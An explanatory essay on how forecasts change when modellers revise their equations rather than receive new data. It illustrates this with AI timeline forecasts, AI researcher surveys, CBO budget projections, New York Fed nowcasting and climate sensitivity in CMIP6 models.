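# When changing a forecasting model moves its forecast more than new data does

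## What a model forecast is made of, and the ways it can change

A forecasting model is a set of equations that turns what people know about the present and assume about the future into an estimate of something that has not happened yet. Central banks use such models for inflation, epidemiologists for hospital admissions and climate scientists for temperature. In recent years, several research groups have also built them to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do various kinds of human work. The estimates usually change over time, sometimes because there are new observations and sometimes because the modellers have rewritten the equations.

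In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, replaced the model it had published that April, and its central estimate of when programming would be fully automated shifted later by three to five years. The group said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Most of the shift therefore did not reflect new events, though most readers would assume it did.

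### The parts of a forecast

Suppose a household uses a spreadsheet to forecast next year's electricity bill. In the spreadsheet, electricity use rises in a straight line as the weather gets colder, and the bill equals the units used times the price per unit. These equations, and the assumed causal links behind them, are the model's *structure*. The number of extra units used for each degree of cold is a *parameter*, a number in the equations that the household estimates from old bills or guesses. The assumed paths of prices and temperatures over the next year come from outside the model and are called *input projections*. With the latest meter readings entered, the spreadsheet forecasts a bill of £1,320 for the year.

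That figure can change for at least eight reasons.

| What changed | In the household's case |
|---|---|
| New observations | January's meter reading comes in higher than expected. |
| A different measuring instrument | The supplier swaps a meter that ran slow for an accurate one, so the same use shows up as more units. |
| Re-estimated parameters | With a second winter of bills, the household recalculates what a degree of cold costs. |
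| New input projections | The supplier announces a price rise for the autumn. |
| New structure | The household learns that its heat pump loses efficiency in deep cold, and replaces the straight line with a curve. |
| A corrected coding error | The annual total had left out December. |
| Judgement on top of the output | The spreadsheet gives £1,320 and the household budgets £1,400, because something always breaks. |
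| A changed definition | "The bill" now includes gas. |

Published revisions usually combine several of these changes. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a useful example because it lists the group's reasons separately. The group was forecasting when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date (the arrival is equally likely to come before or after it) from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the argument rested on the *time horizon*, which is measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

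The group had switched to a new version of METR's test, which is a change of instrument, and had added results for three newly evaluated models, which are new observations. It had also re-estimated how long the time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved to 4.5. Finally, after being impressed by a new model from the AI company Anthropic, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, a parameter set by judgement, from three years to one. These causes overlap. The doubling time was shortened partly because the trend was faster on METR's new test than on the old one, so part of the re-estimate came from the change of instrument. The group did not break down the year and a half by cause.

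The update that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 has examples of most of the other causes. The modellers changed the structure by adding the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software. They also removed an approximation from the code that treated today's rate of progress as equal to the rate without any help from AI. The approximation was harmless while AI contributed little, but by 2026 it would have made the predicted dates too early. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, adjusted the model's output by judgement, lowering its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because 70% seemed overconfident. Input projections can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Halstead noted that the projections of computing power and labour dated from the previous December, and had since come to expect more spending on AI.

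Some reported changes never happened. In January 2026 the group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* because several newspapers had compared its old most likely date with a new median. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median is later than the most likely year, so this comparison produces an apparent delay even when the forecast hasn't changed. The newspapers had also mistaken the default display on the group's website, which used Lifland's parameters, for Kokotajlo's view.

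### When the question changes

Changing the definition of the event being forecast can move the forecast more than any other change. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when machines would outperform people at everything. In one wording, 1,714 people estimated when unaided machines could accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, 774 people estimated when the same would hold for every *occupation*. The survey team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

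An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to lie close together, and they are 69 years apart. For comparison, the date for tasks had moved by 13 years since the survey of summer 2022, an interval in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. (It moved from 2060. The 2022 report had given 2059, and small changes to the code and the data cleaning account for the extra year.)

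It is unclear why the gap is so wide. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. The question doesn't support that reading, because both wordings told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have ignored that instruction, a possibility that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mentioned along with several others in the preprint of the survey. Only the task wording asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through these examples may have made people more cautious. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

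The form of the answer also affected the forecast. Respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines mastering every task put it 17 years away. For those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the figure was 34 years.

An analyst's choices can change a forecast even when the survey answers stay the same. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the task and occupation answers, fitted more flexible curves and took the median of the curves instead of their average. Together, these changes moved the year by which the forecast reached a 50% chance to 2073, with no new respondents. Adamczewski had moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement and very low confidence that using the median was.

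Newer surveys are not directly comparable with the old one either. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an expert median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The three-year difference from 2047 is not necessarily a delay, because the institute's definition covered only non-physical work and the event being forecast was a majority of its panel agreeing that AGI exists. The 2050 date also assumed that this would happen before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both opinions would see a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, so their even-chance date would fall between those years.

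Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Updating inside a fixed model

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a new observation should change an opinion. It starts from a list of hypotheses, each with a probability. For every hypothesis one asks how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, multiplies this by the hypothesis's starting probability, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

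P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the observation, and P(E) is the sum of the products over the whole list.

Suppose the household thinks its heat pump is probably sound but may be faulty. A sound pump means a yearly bill of £1,200 and a faulty one £1,800. Then January's reading is above 600 units.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of so high a reading | Product | New probability |
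|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pump | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | 40% |
| Faulty pump | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 60% |

The weighted average of the two bills was £1,320 before the reading and is £1,560 after it. The extra £240 is a *data revision*, because it comes from putting a new observation through unchanged equations. In practice, the household has *re-run* its model. Re-estimating a parameter is much the same, but with a longer list of hypotheses, because every possible value of the parameter counts as one.

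Someone then reads in the manual that even a pump in good condition loses efficiency in deep cold if it is of this type. Under this explanation, a high January reading has a 90% chance, and the yearly bill comes to £1,400 because the summer months stay cheap. The household rebuilds the spreadsheet, and the resulting change in the forecast is a *structural revision*.

Bayes' rule could not have added the curve, because it only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list. A missing hypothesis in effect has a starting probability of zero, and since the rule multiplies that starting probability, ten more winters of meter readings would have left it at zero. Somebody had to think of the curve first. The household must then decide what probability the curve would have deserved before the January reading, and reduce the probabilities of the other two hypotheses to make room. The forecast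 drops from £1,560 to about £1,507 if the household chooses 10%, and to about £1,429 if it chooses 50%. The meter reading is the same in both cases and does not settle which starting probability is right. Philosophers and statisticians have offered competing theories of how to choose one.

A structural revision can reflect more than opinion. The household learned something true from its manual, but the lesson was as much about its own reasoning as about its electricity, and it could have learned it in July without taking a reading. The December 2025 revision was partly of this kind, because the modellers noticed that their earlier equations had unintentionally assumed that improvements in AI software never get harder to find.

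### Forecasts and conditional projections

Climate scientists carefully distinguish forecasts from conditional projections, which other modellers often blur together. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with some probability, while a *conditional projection* is a claim about what follows if certain assumptions hold. The World Bank's climate portal separates climate projections from predictions because projections depend on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized". It adds that a projection branded "most likely" becomes a prediction. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

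A modeller can move a conditional projection by changing its condition while keeping the same data and equations. If the condition isn't met, the outcome is little evidence of whether the projection was any good.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. Its supplementary material had implied that they did, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming that there would be none. The group decided that from then on its dates would be conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. A date it published in 2025 and one it published in late 2026 may therefore be forecasts of different quantities.

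Turning such a projection into a forecast also requires estimating how likely its condition is to hold. Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 is conditional on no slowdown. A reader who sees a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that would push the milestone past that date should therefore put the probability at 45%, which is 75% of 60%.

### Timelines and takeoff

*AI timelines* are forecasts of the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. *AI takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, or the speed of that transition. Two people can agree that AI will automate programming in 2028 but disagree about whether far-superhuman AI will follow in ten months or ten years. A forecast date for far-superhuman AI adds the timeline and the takeoff together, so when that date changes, readers need to check which of the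 two changed.

The forecast date of an AI milestone and the forecast speed of progress after it often move separately. The training run that the AI Futures Project added in August 2026 made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower, while the group's dates for the Automated Coder moved slightly earlier. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast date by which machines would master every task moved from 2061 to 2047 between 2016 and 2023. Over the same years, the median respondent's chance of AI becoming vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point stayed at 10%, and the chance of it happening within thirty years rose from 50% to 60%.

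The evidence behind them also differs. Every new AI model adds a data point to a trend in time horizons, whereas there has been very little to measure about takeoff, and people have mostly argued about structure. In December 2025 Kokotajlo did not expect much empirical evidence on takeoff within the next year, but some arrived in autumn 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that makes all human AI researchers at a company unnecessary. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now thought it likely in 2027, assuming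 no substantial deliberate slowdown.

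## How to split a forecast revision between structure and data

The AI Futures Project said that improvements to its model had moved its dates more than new evidence had. Readers could see the old and new forecasts, but not how much each cause had contributed to the difference. To split that difference between structure and data, someone has to calculate two more forecasts that nobody held: one from the old equations with the new data, and one from the new equations with the old data.

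### The four runs

The procedure has five steps.

1. Keep the old version. This means the code, the parameter values, the input projections and the data as they stood on the day of the forecast. Statistical agencies often correct their figures later, so downloading the old data again may not recover them.
2. Fix the question. Every run has to forecast the same event and count from the same date. Otherwise a forecast of "70 months from now" becomes 64 after half a year in which nobody learned anything.
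3. Run all four combinations: the old model on the old data, the old model on the new data, the new model on the old data, and the new model on the new data. The old model on the old data should reproduce the published forecast. If it doesn't, something else has changed, such as a corrected coding error.
4. Take the differences between the runs.
5. Report the four results and the differences, and say in which order the changes were made.

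If the model uses random simulation, all four runs should use the same random draws, so that random variation is not mistaken for a revision. Input projections, such as future computing power, should either stay fixed across all runs or count as a third change with its own runs.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will be able to do a certain job once its time horizon has doubled ten times, roughly a thousandfold increase. The forecaster estimates that the next doubling will take 7 months using the old data and 5 months using the new data. In the old structure all ten doublings take equally long, while in the new one each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, perhaps because AI is speeding up AI research.

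With equal doublings, the wait is ten times the length of the next one. With shrinking doublings, it is the length of the next one, *d*, times a smaller number:

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = d × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.51 × d

The four runs therefore give these answers, in months:

| | Old data (7 months) | New data (5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Old structure (equal doublings) | 70 | 50 |
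| New structure (each 10% shorter) | 45.6 | 32.6 |

The forecast has moved from 70 months to 32.6, a revision of 37.4 months.

### Why the order matters

The revision from 70 to 32.6 months can be split in two ways. Changing the data first moves the forecast from 70 to 50 and then to 32.6, which attributes 20 months to data and 17.4 to structure. Changing the structure first moves it from 70 to 45.6 and then to 32.6, which attributes 24.4 months to structure and 13 to data. Both splits are correct, so whether the new data or the new model moved the forecast more depends on which was changed first.

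| Months due to | Data | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Data changed first | 20.0 | 17.4 |
| Structure changed first | 13.0 | 24.4 |
| Average of both orders | 16.5 | 20.9 |

The new data shorten the next doubling by two months. If all ten doublings are equally long, each becomes two months shorter, and the forecast moves 20 months earlier. If each doubling is shorter than the last, the same data take less time off the later ones, and the forecast moves only 13 months earlier. The 7-month difference results from the new data and the new structure together, and the order in which they are applied determines which one it is attributed to.

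Averaging over both orders divides those 7 months equally. Economists call this the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in the 1950s for sharing the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. The parts add up to the whole revision, and nobody can enlarge one of them by choosing a convenient order. But the equal division is a convention. It adds no information about the 7 months beyond what the four runs provided, and it doesn't show whether the new structure is any good. Someone who accepts the new data but rejects the new equations needs the 50 from the table, not the average.

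Whether the order matters also depends on the unit. In percentages it doesn't matter here, because the forecast is one number multiplied by another. The new data shorten the wait by 29% and the new structure by 35%, whichever comes first. Suppose instead that each doubling were half a month shorter than the last. The four answers would be 70, 50, 47.5 and 27.5. The changes in months would then be the same in both orders (20 for data, 22.5 for structure), but the percentages would differ. In most real models the parts combine in more complicated ways, and the split depends on the order in either unit.

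The claim that structure "moved the forecast more" is well supported if it holds whether the structure or the data is updated first. If the answer depends on the order, as it does in some months here, it is more accurate to report that the two changes were of similar size and overlapped.

The work grows quickly with the number of changes. Three changes need 8 runs and can be made in 6 orders. Covering all eight reasons the household's electricity forecast could change would take 256 runs, with 40,320 possible orders. Modellers therefore tend to group the changes or keep to one order. Some publish only the most useful pair of runs, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta did when it ran two versions of its GDPNow model on the same data.

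### The Congressional Budget Office's three categories

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares budget projections for Congress and regularly explains why they have changed. The projections are conditional on tax and spending laws generally staying as they are. CBO sorts every change into one of three categories. *Legislative* changes come from new laws, which change that condition. *Economic* changes come from revisions to CBO's forecast of things like output, wages, inflation and interest rates. *Technical* changes are all the rest. *An Update to the Budget and Economic Outlook* (June 2024) gives as examples of technical changes revisions to CBO's budget models, new information from federal agencies, and changes in how agencies run their programmes.

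None of the three categories corresponds to structure. The technical changes of June 2024, which added $1.1 trillion to projected deficits over ten years, combined different kinds of revision. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had cost more so far that year than CBO expected, which is a new observation. Subsidies for private health insurance were drawing in more people than CBO had estimated, which is closer to a re-estimated parameter. The changes also involved a judgement about probability, because they included a proposed rule to reduce student debt, and CBO typically counts only part of a proposed rule's effect, often half, to allow for the chance that the rule never takes force.

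Even revisions that reflect economic changes can count as technical. CBO usually updates its projections of the insurance subsidies only in spring, so its February 2024 subsidy projections did not yet reflect recent economic and demographic changes, including a surge in immigration. When CBO included those changes in June, it recorded their effect as technical.

The February 2026 projections show how much the choice of categories affects the explanation of a revision. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, CBO director Phillip Swagel reported that the projected deficit for 2026 to 2035 had risen from $21.8 trillion to $23.1 trillion since January 2025. Legislative changes had added $3.4 trillion and economic changes $0.7 trillion, while technical changes had subtracted $2.7 trillion. The technical reduction came mostly from tariffs rather than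 from corrections to CBO's models. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a nonprofit that follows US fiscal policy, itemised the technical changes in *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026). Extra revenue, mainly from tariffs, reduced the deficit by $4.2 trillion, and higher spending, mainly on health care and veterans, added back $2.0 trillion. The tariff increases were as much a policy decision as any tax cut, but they counted as technical changes because Congress had not passed them as laws.

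Swagel also sorted the revision by cause. In this breakdown, the 2025 reconciliation act, a large law on taxes and spending, added $4.7 trillion, administrative actions on immigration added $0.5 trillion, and higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion. These figures include each policy's effects on the economy and on interest payments. The act's total is larger than that of the whole legislative category, partly because it includes those effects and partly because the category also includes savings from the end of some emergency spending. Readers need this second breakdown of the same revision to learn how the government's decisions changed the deficit.

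As in the doubling example, CBO's policy estimates depend on which change is counted first. In a working paper on its methods, CBO (2026) explained that it measured the act against the January 2025 projections, updated for court decisions and administrative actions up to 10 April 2025. It therefore counted the act before later changes to tariffs and immigration policy, and it warned that those changes interact with the act.

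One of CBO's parameters shows how such an interaction can arise. To estimate a tax cut's short-run effect on the economy, CBO estimates the extra demand it creates and applies a multiplier. Each extra dollar of demand adds $1.15 to output over four quarters if the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate is not near zero. If the rate is near zero, CBO uses a larger multiplier, because the Federal Reserve is then less likely to counteract the stimulus. CBO would therefore estimate a larger effect for the same tax cut if it switched to an economic forecast with interest rates near zero before adding the law rather than after.

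CBO's system suits its purpose, because Congress mostly wants to know what its own laws have done, and the legislative category comes close to measuring that. A reader who wants to know how much CBO's equations have changed would have to go through the technical category item by item. Even that might miss some changes, since CBO developed new methods for parts of the 2025 act and used their results in its economic projections.

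### "News" in short-term GDP forecasts

Forecasters of gross domestic product (GDP) have a more exact method, though for a narrower question. The first official estimate of US GDP appears about a month after the quarter ends. Until then, forecasters estimate GDP from monthly figures such as jobs, retail sales and factory output, and revise the estimate as each figure comes out. They call this *nowcasting*. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2012) sets out a way to trace every revision to the figures that caused it, and credits the method to earlier work by Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno.

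The method needs a model that predicts all the monthly figures as well as GDP. A common choice is a dynamic factor model, in which a few unobserved factors, such as the general state of the economy, drive dozens of published series. Before each release, the model already contains a prediction of the number. The difference between the published number and this prediction is the *news*, and the revision is a weighted sum:

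revision to the GDP forecast = sum over all new figures of [weight × (published figure − predicted figure)]

The weight depends on how much the figure helps predict GDP, given everything else already in the model. A terrible jobs report would not change the forecast if the model had predicted it exactly.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York used to publish this breakdown every week. Its *Nowcasting Report* for 5 April 2019 shows that the model had predicted 61,500 new jobs for March, while the official figure was 196,000. The model added 0.000168 percentage points to its GDP growth forecast for every thousand jobs above its prediction, so the extra 134,500 jobs raised the forecast by only 0.023 points. Corrections to earlier figures raised it by 0.064 points, and re-estimating the model's parameters raised it by 0.004.

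As with structure and data, the order can change how a revision is split among individual figures. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) point out in *Nowcasting* that the news in a figure depends on when it comes out relative to the others. If two surveys carry much the same information, the earlier one produces the surprise, because the model has already adjusted its prediction of the later one by the time it appears. The publication calendar, not the forecaster, sets this order. When several figures come out at once, the formula calculates their weights together, and the contributions still add up exactly. Modellers who rewrite their equations rarely have such a calendar, but they could keep a dated log of their changes and use that order.

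The news formula divides up the data revision. It attributes none of the change to structure, because the old and new forecasts come from the same equations. In deriving it, Bańbura and colleagues also set aside corrections to old figures and uncertainty about the parameters. The New York Fed's two extra lines partly fill that gap. Common software has similar limits. The Python statistics package statsmodels reports the effect of corrected figures only as a single total, according to its documentation page *Forecasting, updating datasets, and the "news"*. It does not account for changes in variables that come from outside the model, which would include most input projections.

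The formula can also produce strange results when economic conditions fall outside the range the equations were built for. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what the new model would have shown in spring 2020. When the April job losses came out far worse than the model had predicted, the forecast for the second quarter fell to an annual rate of −143.1%, which is impossible because an economy cannot shrink by more than 100%. The forecast recovered over the following weeks, partly because of better news and partly because the model re-estimated which observations to treat as outliers. It ended at about −36%, compared with a first official estimate of −32.9%.

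### When the split breaks down

Often part or all of the old version is gone. A group that deleted its old code but kept its old data still has the published forecast and can run the new model on both data sets. In the doubling example, the published forecast is 70, and the new model gives 45.6 on the old data and 32.6 on the new. The group can compute only the structure-first split, in which structure accounts for nearly twice as much of the revision as data. A group that kept its old code but overwrote its old data can instead run the old model on the new data, which gives 50. It can compute only the data-first split, in which data accounts for more than structure. Which change looks more important therefore depends on which files the group kept. A group that kept neither can compute only the total revision.

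An old model may also still be available but unable to handle the new data. The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 because the pandemic's wild swings had made the model hard to estimate. When Almuzara and colleagues compared the accuracy of the old and new versions, they reported the old one's errors only through the end of 2019, so the comparison leaves out the years in which the new structure mattered most.

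A more common difficulty is that modellers change the equations and re-estimate the parameters in the same step. The doubling example avoided this by using 7 months in both structures, but a real forecaster would fit each structure to past observations. Suppose the old data show that three past doublings took 21 months in total. The old structure then gives 7 months for each of them and for the next one. The new structure, in which each doubling is shorter than the last, gives 7.7, 7.0 and 6.3 months for the past doublings and about 5.6 for the next. With the same data and equations, ten more doublings then take 36.8 months under the new structure, instead of the 45.6 they took when the next doubling was set at 7 months.

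If the new data are three doublings that took 15 months, the four answers become 70, 50, 36.8 and 26.3. Structure now accounts for more of the revision than data, whichever is changed first, so refitting gives a clear answer where a shared parameter did not. Fitting each model separately to each data set is usually fairer, because a parameter estimated under one set of equations may mean something else under another. Forecasters should still report which method they used. Anyone who wants to isolate the effect of refitting can treat it as a third change, though this requires more runs.

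The New York Fed's reconstruction of 2020 added a new piece of structure, a "COVID factor", at the quarterly re-estimation on 1 April. This component is active only from March to September 2020 and captures the movements that the pandemic caused in many series at once. That week, the forecast for the second quarter fell from 1.4% to −2.2%, but the published account does not separate the effect of the new factor from that of the new parameter values. Almuzara and colleagues estimate that the share of the forecast's total movement due to re-estimation, including changes in the treatment of outliers, rose from 6.3% in 2017–2019 to 19.0% in 2021–2022.

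The COVID factor also raises a problem that more runs cannot solve. The New York Fed's researchers added it because of what had happened in 2020. The four-run method would count its effect as structural, which is arithmetically correct because the equations changed. But this is misleading as an explanation of why the forecast moved, because nobody would have written those equations without the pandemic data. Modellers can check for this problem by asking whether the argument for the new structure would have persuaded them before the new data came in. The COVID factor fails this test, while the household's new curve passes because the household could have read about its heat pump in July. When a change fails, the modellers can report it on a separate line as a structural revision prompted by data.

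Finally, a new structure sometimes lets modellers use data that the old one left out. The old New York Fed model used only the most recent 15 years of observations. The new one uses everything since 1985, because its equations allow the economy's long-run growth rate and its volatility to drift over time. The figures from the 1980s and 1990s had been public long before 2023, but the old model did not use them. Running the new equations first on the 15-year window and then on the full sample would show how much the older figures contributed. The old equations can also run on the full sample, but they assume a constant average growth rate, so the faster growth of those decades would raise their estimate of current growth.

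## Climate sensitivity: new cloud equations and a reinterpreted temperature record

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual global warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a US panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013. Structural revisions to climate models are unusually easy to spot because modellers use the same simulated experiment to find the sensitivity of every new model. The experiment uses no new weather observations, so if a new generation of models has a different sensitivity, modellers must have changed the equations or the parameters.

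### How a climate model produces a sensitivity

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. To find its sensitivity, modellers start from the carbon dioxide level before industrialisation, abruptly quadruple it and hold it there for 150 simulated years. The extra gas traps heat, so the planet takes in more energy than it sends back to space. As the planet warms it sends back more, and the imbalance shrinks. On a graph, the yearly values of the imbalance and the warming fall roughly on a straight line:

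N = F + λT

N is the energy imbalance in watts per square metre, T is the warming so far, and F is the *forcing*, the imbalance that the added gas causes before any warming. The *feedback parameter* λ is the change in the imbalance for each degree of warming. It is negative in a stable climate, and the closer it is to zero, the more the planet has to warm before the imbalance disappears. Setting N to zero gives the sensitivity, where F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide:

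sensitivity = −F₂ₓ / λ

In practice, modellers extend the line to the point where the imbalance would be zero and halve the warming there, because quadrupling the gas means doubling it twice. This gives an *effective* sensitivity, which is usually lower than the eventual warming from one doubling because the line flattens in many models as the planet warms. Two models from a US government laboratory ended up nearly 1°C above their effective sensitivity when modellers ran them for thousands of years.

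Because λ is in the denominator, small changes in it affect sensitivity most in models that are already sensitive. Flynn and Mauritsen (2020), in *On the climate sensitivity and historical warming evolution*, found an average λ of −1.13 in one generation of models and −1.02 in the next. With a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, those values give sensitivities of 3.3 and 3.6°C. An equal shift, from −0.75 to −0.64, would raise the sensitivity from 4.9 to 5.8°C.

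λ is the sum of several feedbacks, and the cloud feedback is the hardest to calculate. The boxes in a global model are often about 100 kilometres wide, far larger than most clouds. Modellers therefore use simplified formulas, called parameterisations, to estimate the cloud in a box from averages such as its temperature and humidity. Different teams choose different formulas. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) found that cloud feedback varied more between models than any other feedback, and that models with a stronger cloud feedback tended to have a higher sensitivity.

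Low clouds reflect sunlight, so if warming reduces them, the planet absorbs more energy and warms further. Clouds colder than freezing contain both ice and liquid water, and liquid clouds generally reflect more sunlight than icy ones. When warming turns some of the ice to liquid, the clouds become brighter and offset part of the warming. A model that starts with too much ice has too much to melt, so it exaggerates this effect.

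### From the fifth to the sixth generation

Modelling centres around the world run the same set of experiments under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and compare the results. Between its fifth and sixth phases, CMIP5 and CMIP6, the models became more sensitive. These are the figures from Zelinka and colleagues:

| | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Models analysed | 28 | 27 |
| Range of sensitivities | 2.1–4.7°C | 1.8–5.6°C |
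| Mean sensitivity | 3.3°C | 3.9°C |
| Average feedback from low clouds (watts per square metre per degree) | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Ten of the 27 newer models had a sensitivity above 4.5°C, the top of the IPCC's likely range, and nine were above the highest value in CMIP5.

To find the cause, Zelinka and colleagues used a method much like averaging the two orders of a revision. They gave the CMIP5 models the average forcing of the CMIP6 models, made the opposite swap for the CMIP6 models, and averaged the two effects. They did the same for the feedback parameter. Forcing accounted for 0.11°C of the 0.55°C rise and feedback for 0.33°C. The rest came from a change in how forcing and feedback combined within individual models. In CMIP5, the models with the weakest stabilising feedback also had the weakest forcing, which kept their sensitivity down. In CMIP6, the models with the weakest stabilising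 feedback had close to average forcing.

The change in feedback came from clouds, mainly low clouds outside the tropics and especially over the Southern Ocean. Zelinka and colleagues checked this by examining how clouds responded to natural weather variations in simulations without added carbon dioxide. In the CMIP5 models, low clouds over the southern mid-latitudes covered more area and held more water when the sea surface was warmer, but in the CMIP6 models they barely responded. This is plausibly because clouds below freezing contain more liquid water in the newer models, and therefore have less ice to melt.

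Many teams had made that change deliberately. Harvey (2020) reported in *Climate models got hotter. Why they might be overshooting* that researchers had learned such clouds often contain far more liquid than they had suspected. The rise in sensitivity was therefore a structural revision prompted partly by data about what clouds are made of, not about how fast the planet is warming. The case for the new cloud equations did not depend on the sensitivity they would produce.

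The rise in the average is less certain than the table suggests. Zelinka and colleagues calculated that a difference as large as theirs would occur by chance about 16% of the time, so the increase was not statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, although the increase in the spread was. They had first averaged models from the same centre, because near-copies are not independent evidence, leaving 17 centres in CMIP5 and 19 in CMIP6. Flynn and Mauritsen, using a slightly different set of models, reached the opposite conclusion. They generated 100,000 random sets of 25 models on the assumption that nothing had changed since CMIP5, and fewer than 2% of the sets had a mean as high as that of CMIP6. But this treats all 25 models as independent, although some modelling teams share code. The physical explanation is better evidence of a systematic change than either calculation, because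 both groups found the same shift in the same clouds over the same ocean.

The most obvious independent test of the newer models is whether they reproduce the warming since the nineteenth century. Flynn and Mauritsen found that they simulated less warming over that period than the older models, despite being more sensitive. On average, the newer models were colder than the real world from about 1940 and nearly caught up only in the early twenty-first century.

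The likely explanation is aerosols, tiny airborne particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Aerosol cooling grew quickly with industrialisation until about 1970, when clean-air rules began to stabilise it. Most models in both generations simulated too little warming before 1970, and about half offset this with too much warming afterwards. Flynn and Mauritsen concluded that many models overestimate aerosol cooling, and that some of the newer ones overestimate it more.

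Past warming is a weak test of the cloud equations because a model can combine too much warming from carbon dioxide with too much cooling from aerosols and still match the temperature record. Some modelling centres explicitly adjust their models to match it. Zelinka and colleagues also noted that the new cloud feedback is strongest over the Southern Ocean, where the sea carries heat down efficiently, so much of its effect on surface temperature would not have appeared yet.

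The years since 1970 are more informative, because aerosol cooling changed little globally while greenhouse gases increased. Flynn and Mauritsen compared the warming in this period with each model's *transient climate response*, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. No model with a transient response above 2.5°C matched the observed warming. This is evidence against the most sensitive models, but it does not show whether the old or new cloud equations give a more accurate sensitivity. The new equations describe the mixture of ice and liquid better, but a model that uses them can still have the wrong sensitivity if errors in the old clouds had been cancelling out an error elsewhere in the model.

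### CESM2 and the last ice age

The Community Earth System Model (CESM), from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), is one of the most widely used climate models. Its earlier versions had sensitivities between 2 and 4°C. NCAR announced that the new version, CESM2, had a sensitivity of 5.3°C, and noted that other leading models were showing similar increases.

*High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)* (Gettelman, Hannay and colleagues, 2019) traced the rise to cloud feedbacks. The developers had replaced the equations for how ice crystals form, how droplets and crystals grow and fall, and how turbulent air makes low clouds. They had also adjusted the model until it reproduced the twentieth-century temperature trend, which involved making its clouds less sensitive to aerosols. These adjustments also changed how the clouds responded to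 warming, which accounted for part of the higher sensitivity. Because the developers had adjusted the model to fit the twentieth-century trend, its good match to that trend was no longer independent evidence that the sensitivity was right.

The developers had not tested CESM2 against climates of the distant past. Harvey describes how Jiang Zhu, Christopher Poulsen and Bette Otto-Bliesner ran it for the Early Eocene, a hot period about 50 million years ago. The simulated temperatures were far too high. The model also made the last ice age too cold. Chemical and biological traces in sediments indicate that at its height, about 21,000 years ago, the world was probably 4.4 to 6.8°C colder than before industrialisation, but CESM2 simulated a world more than 11°C colder.

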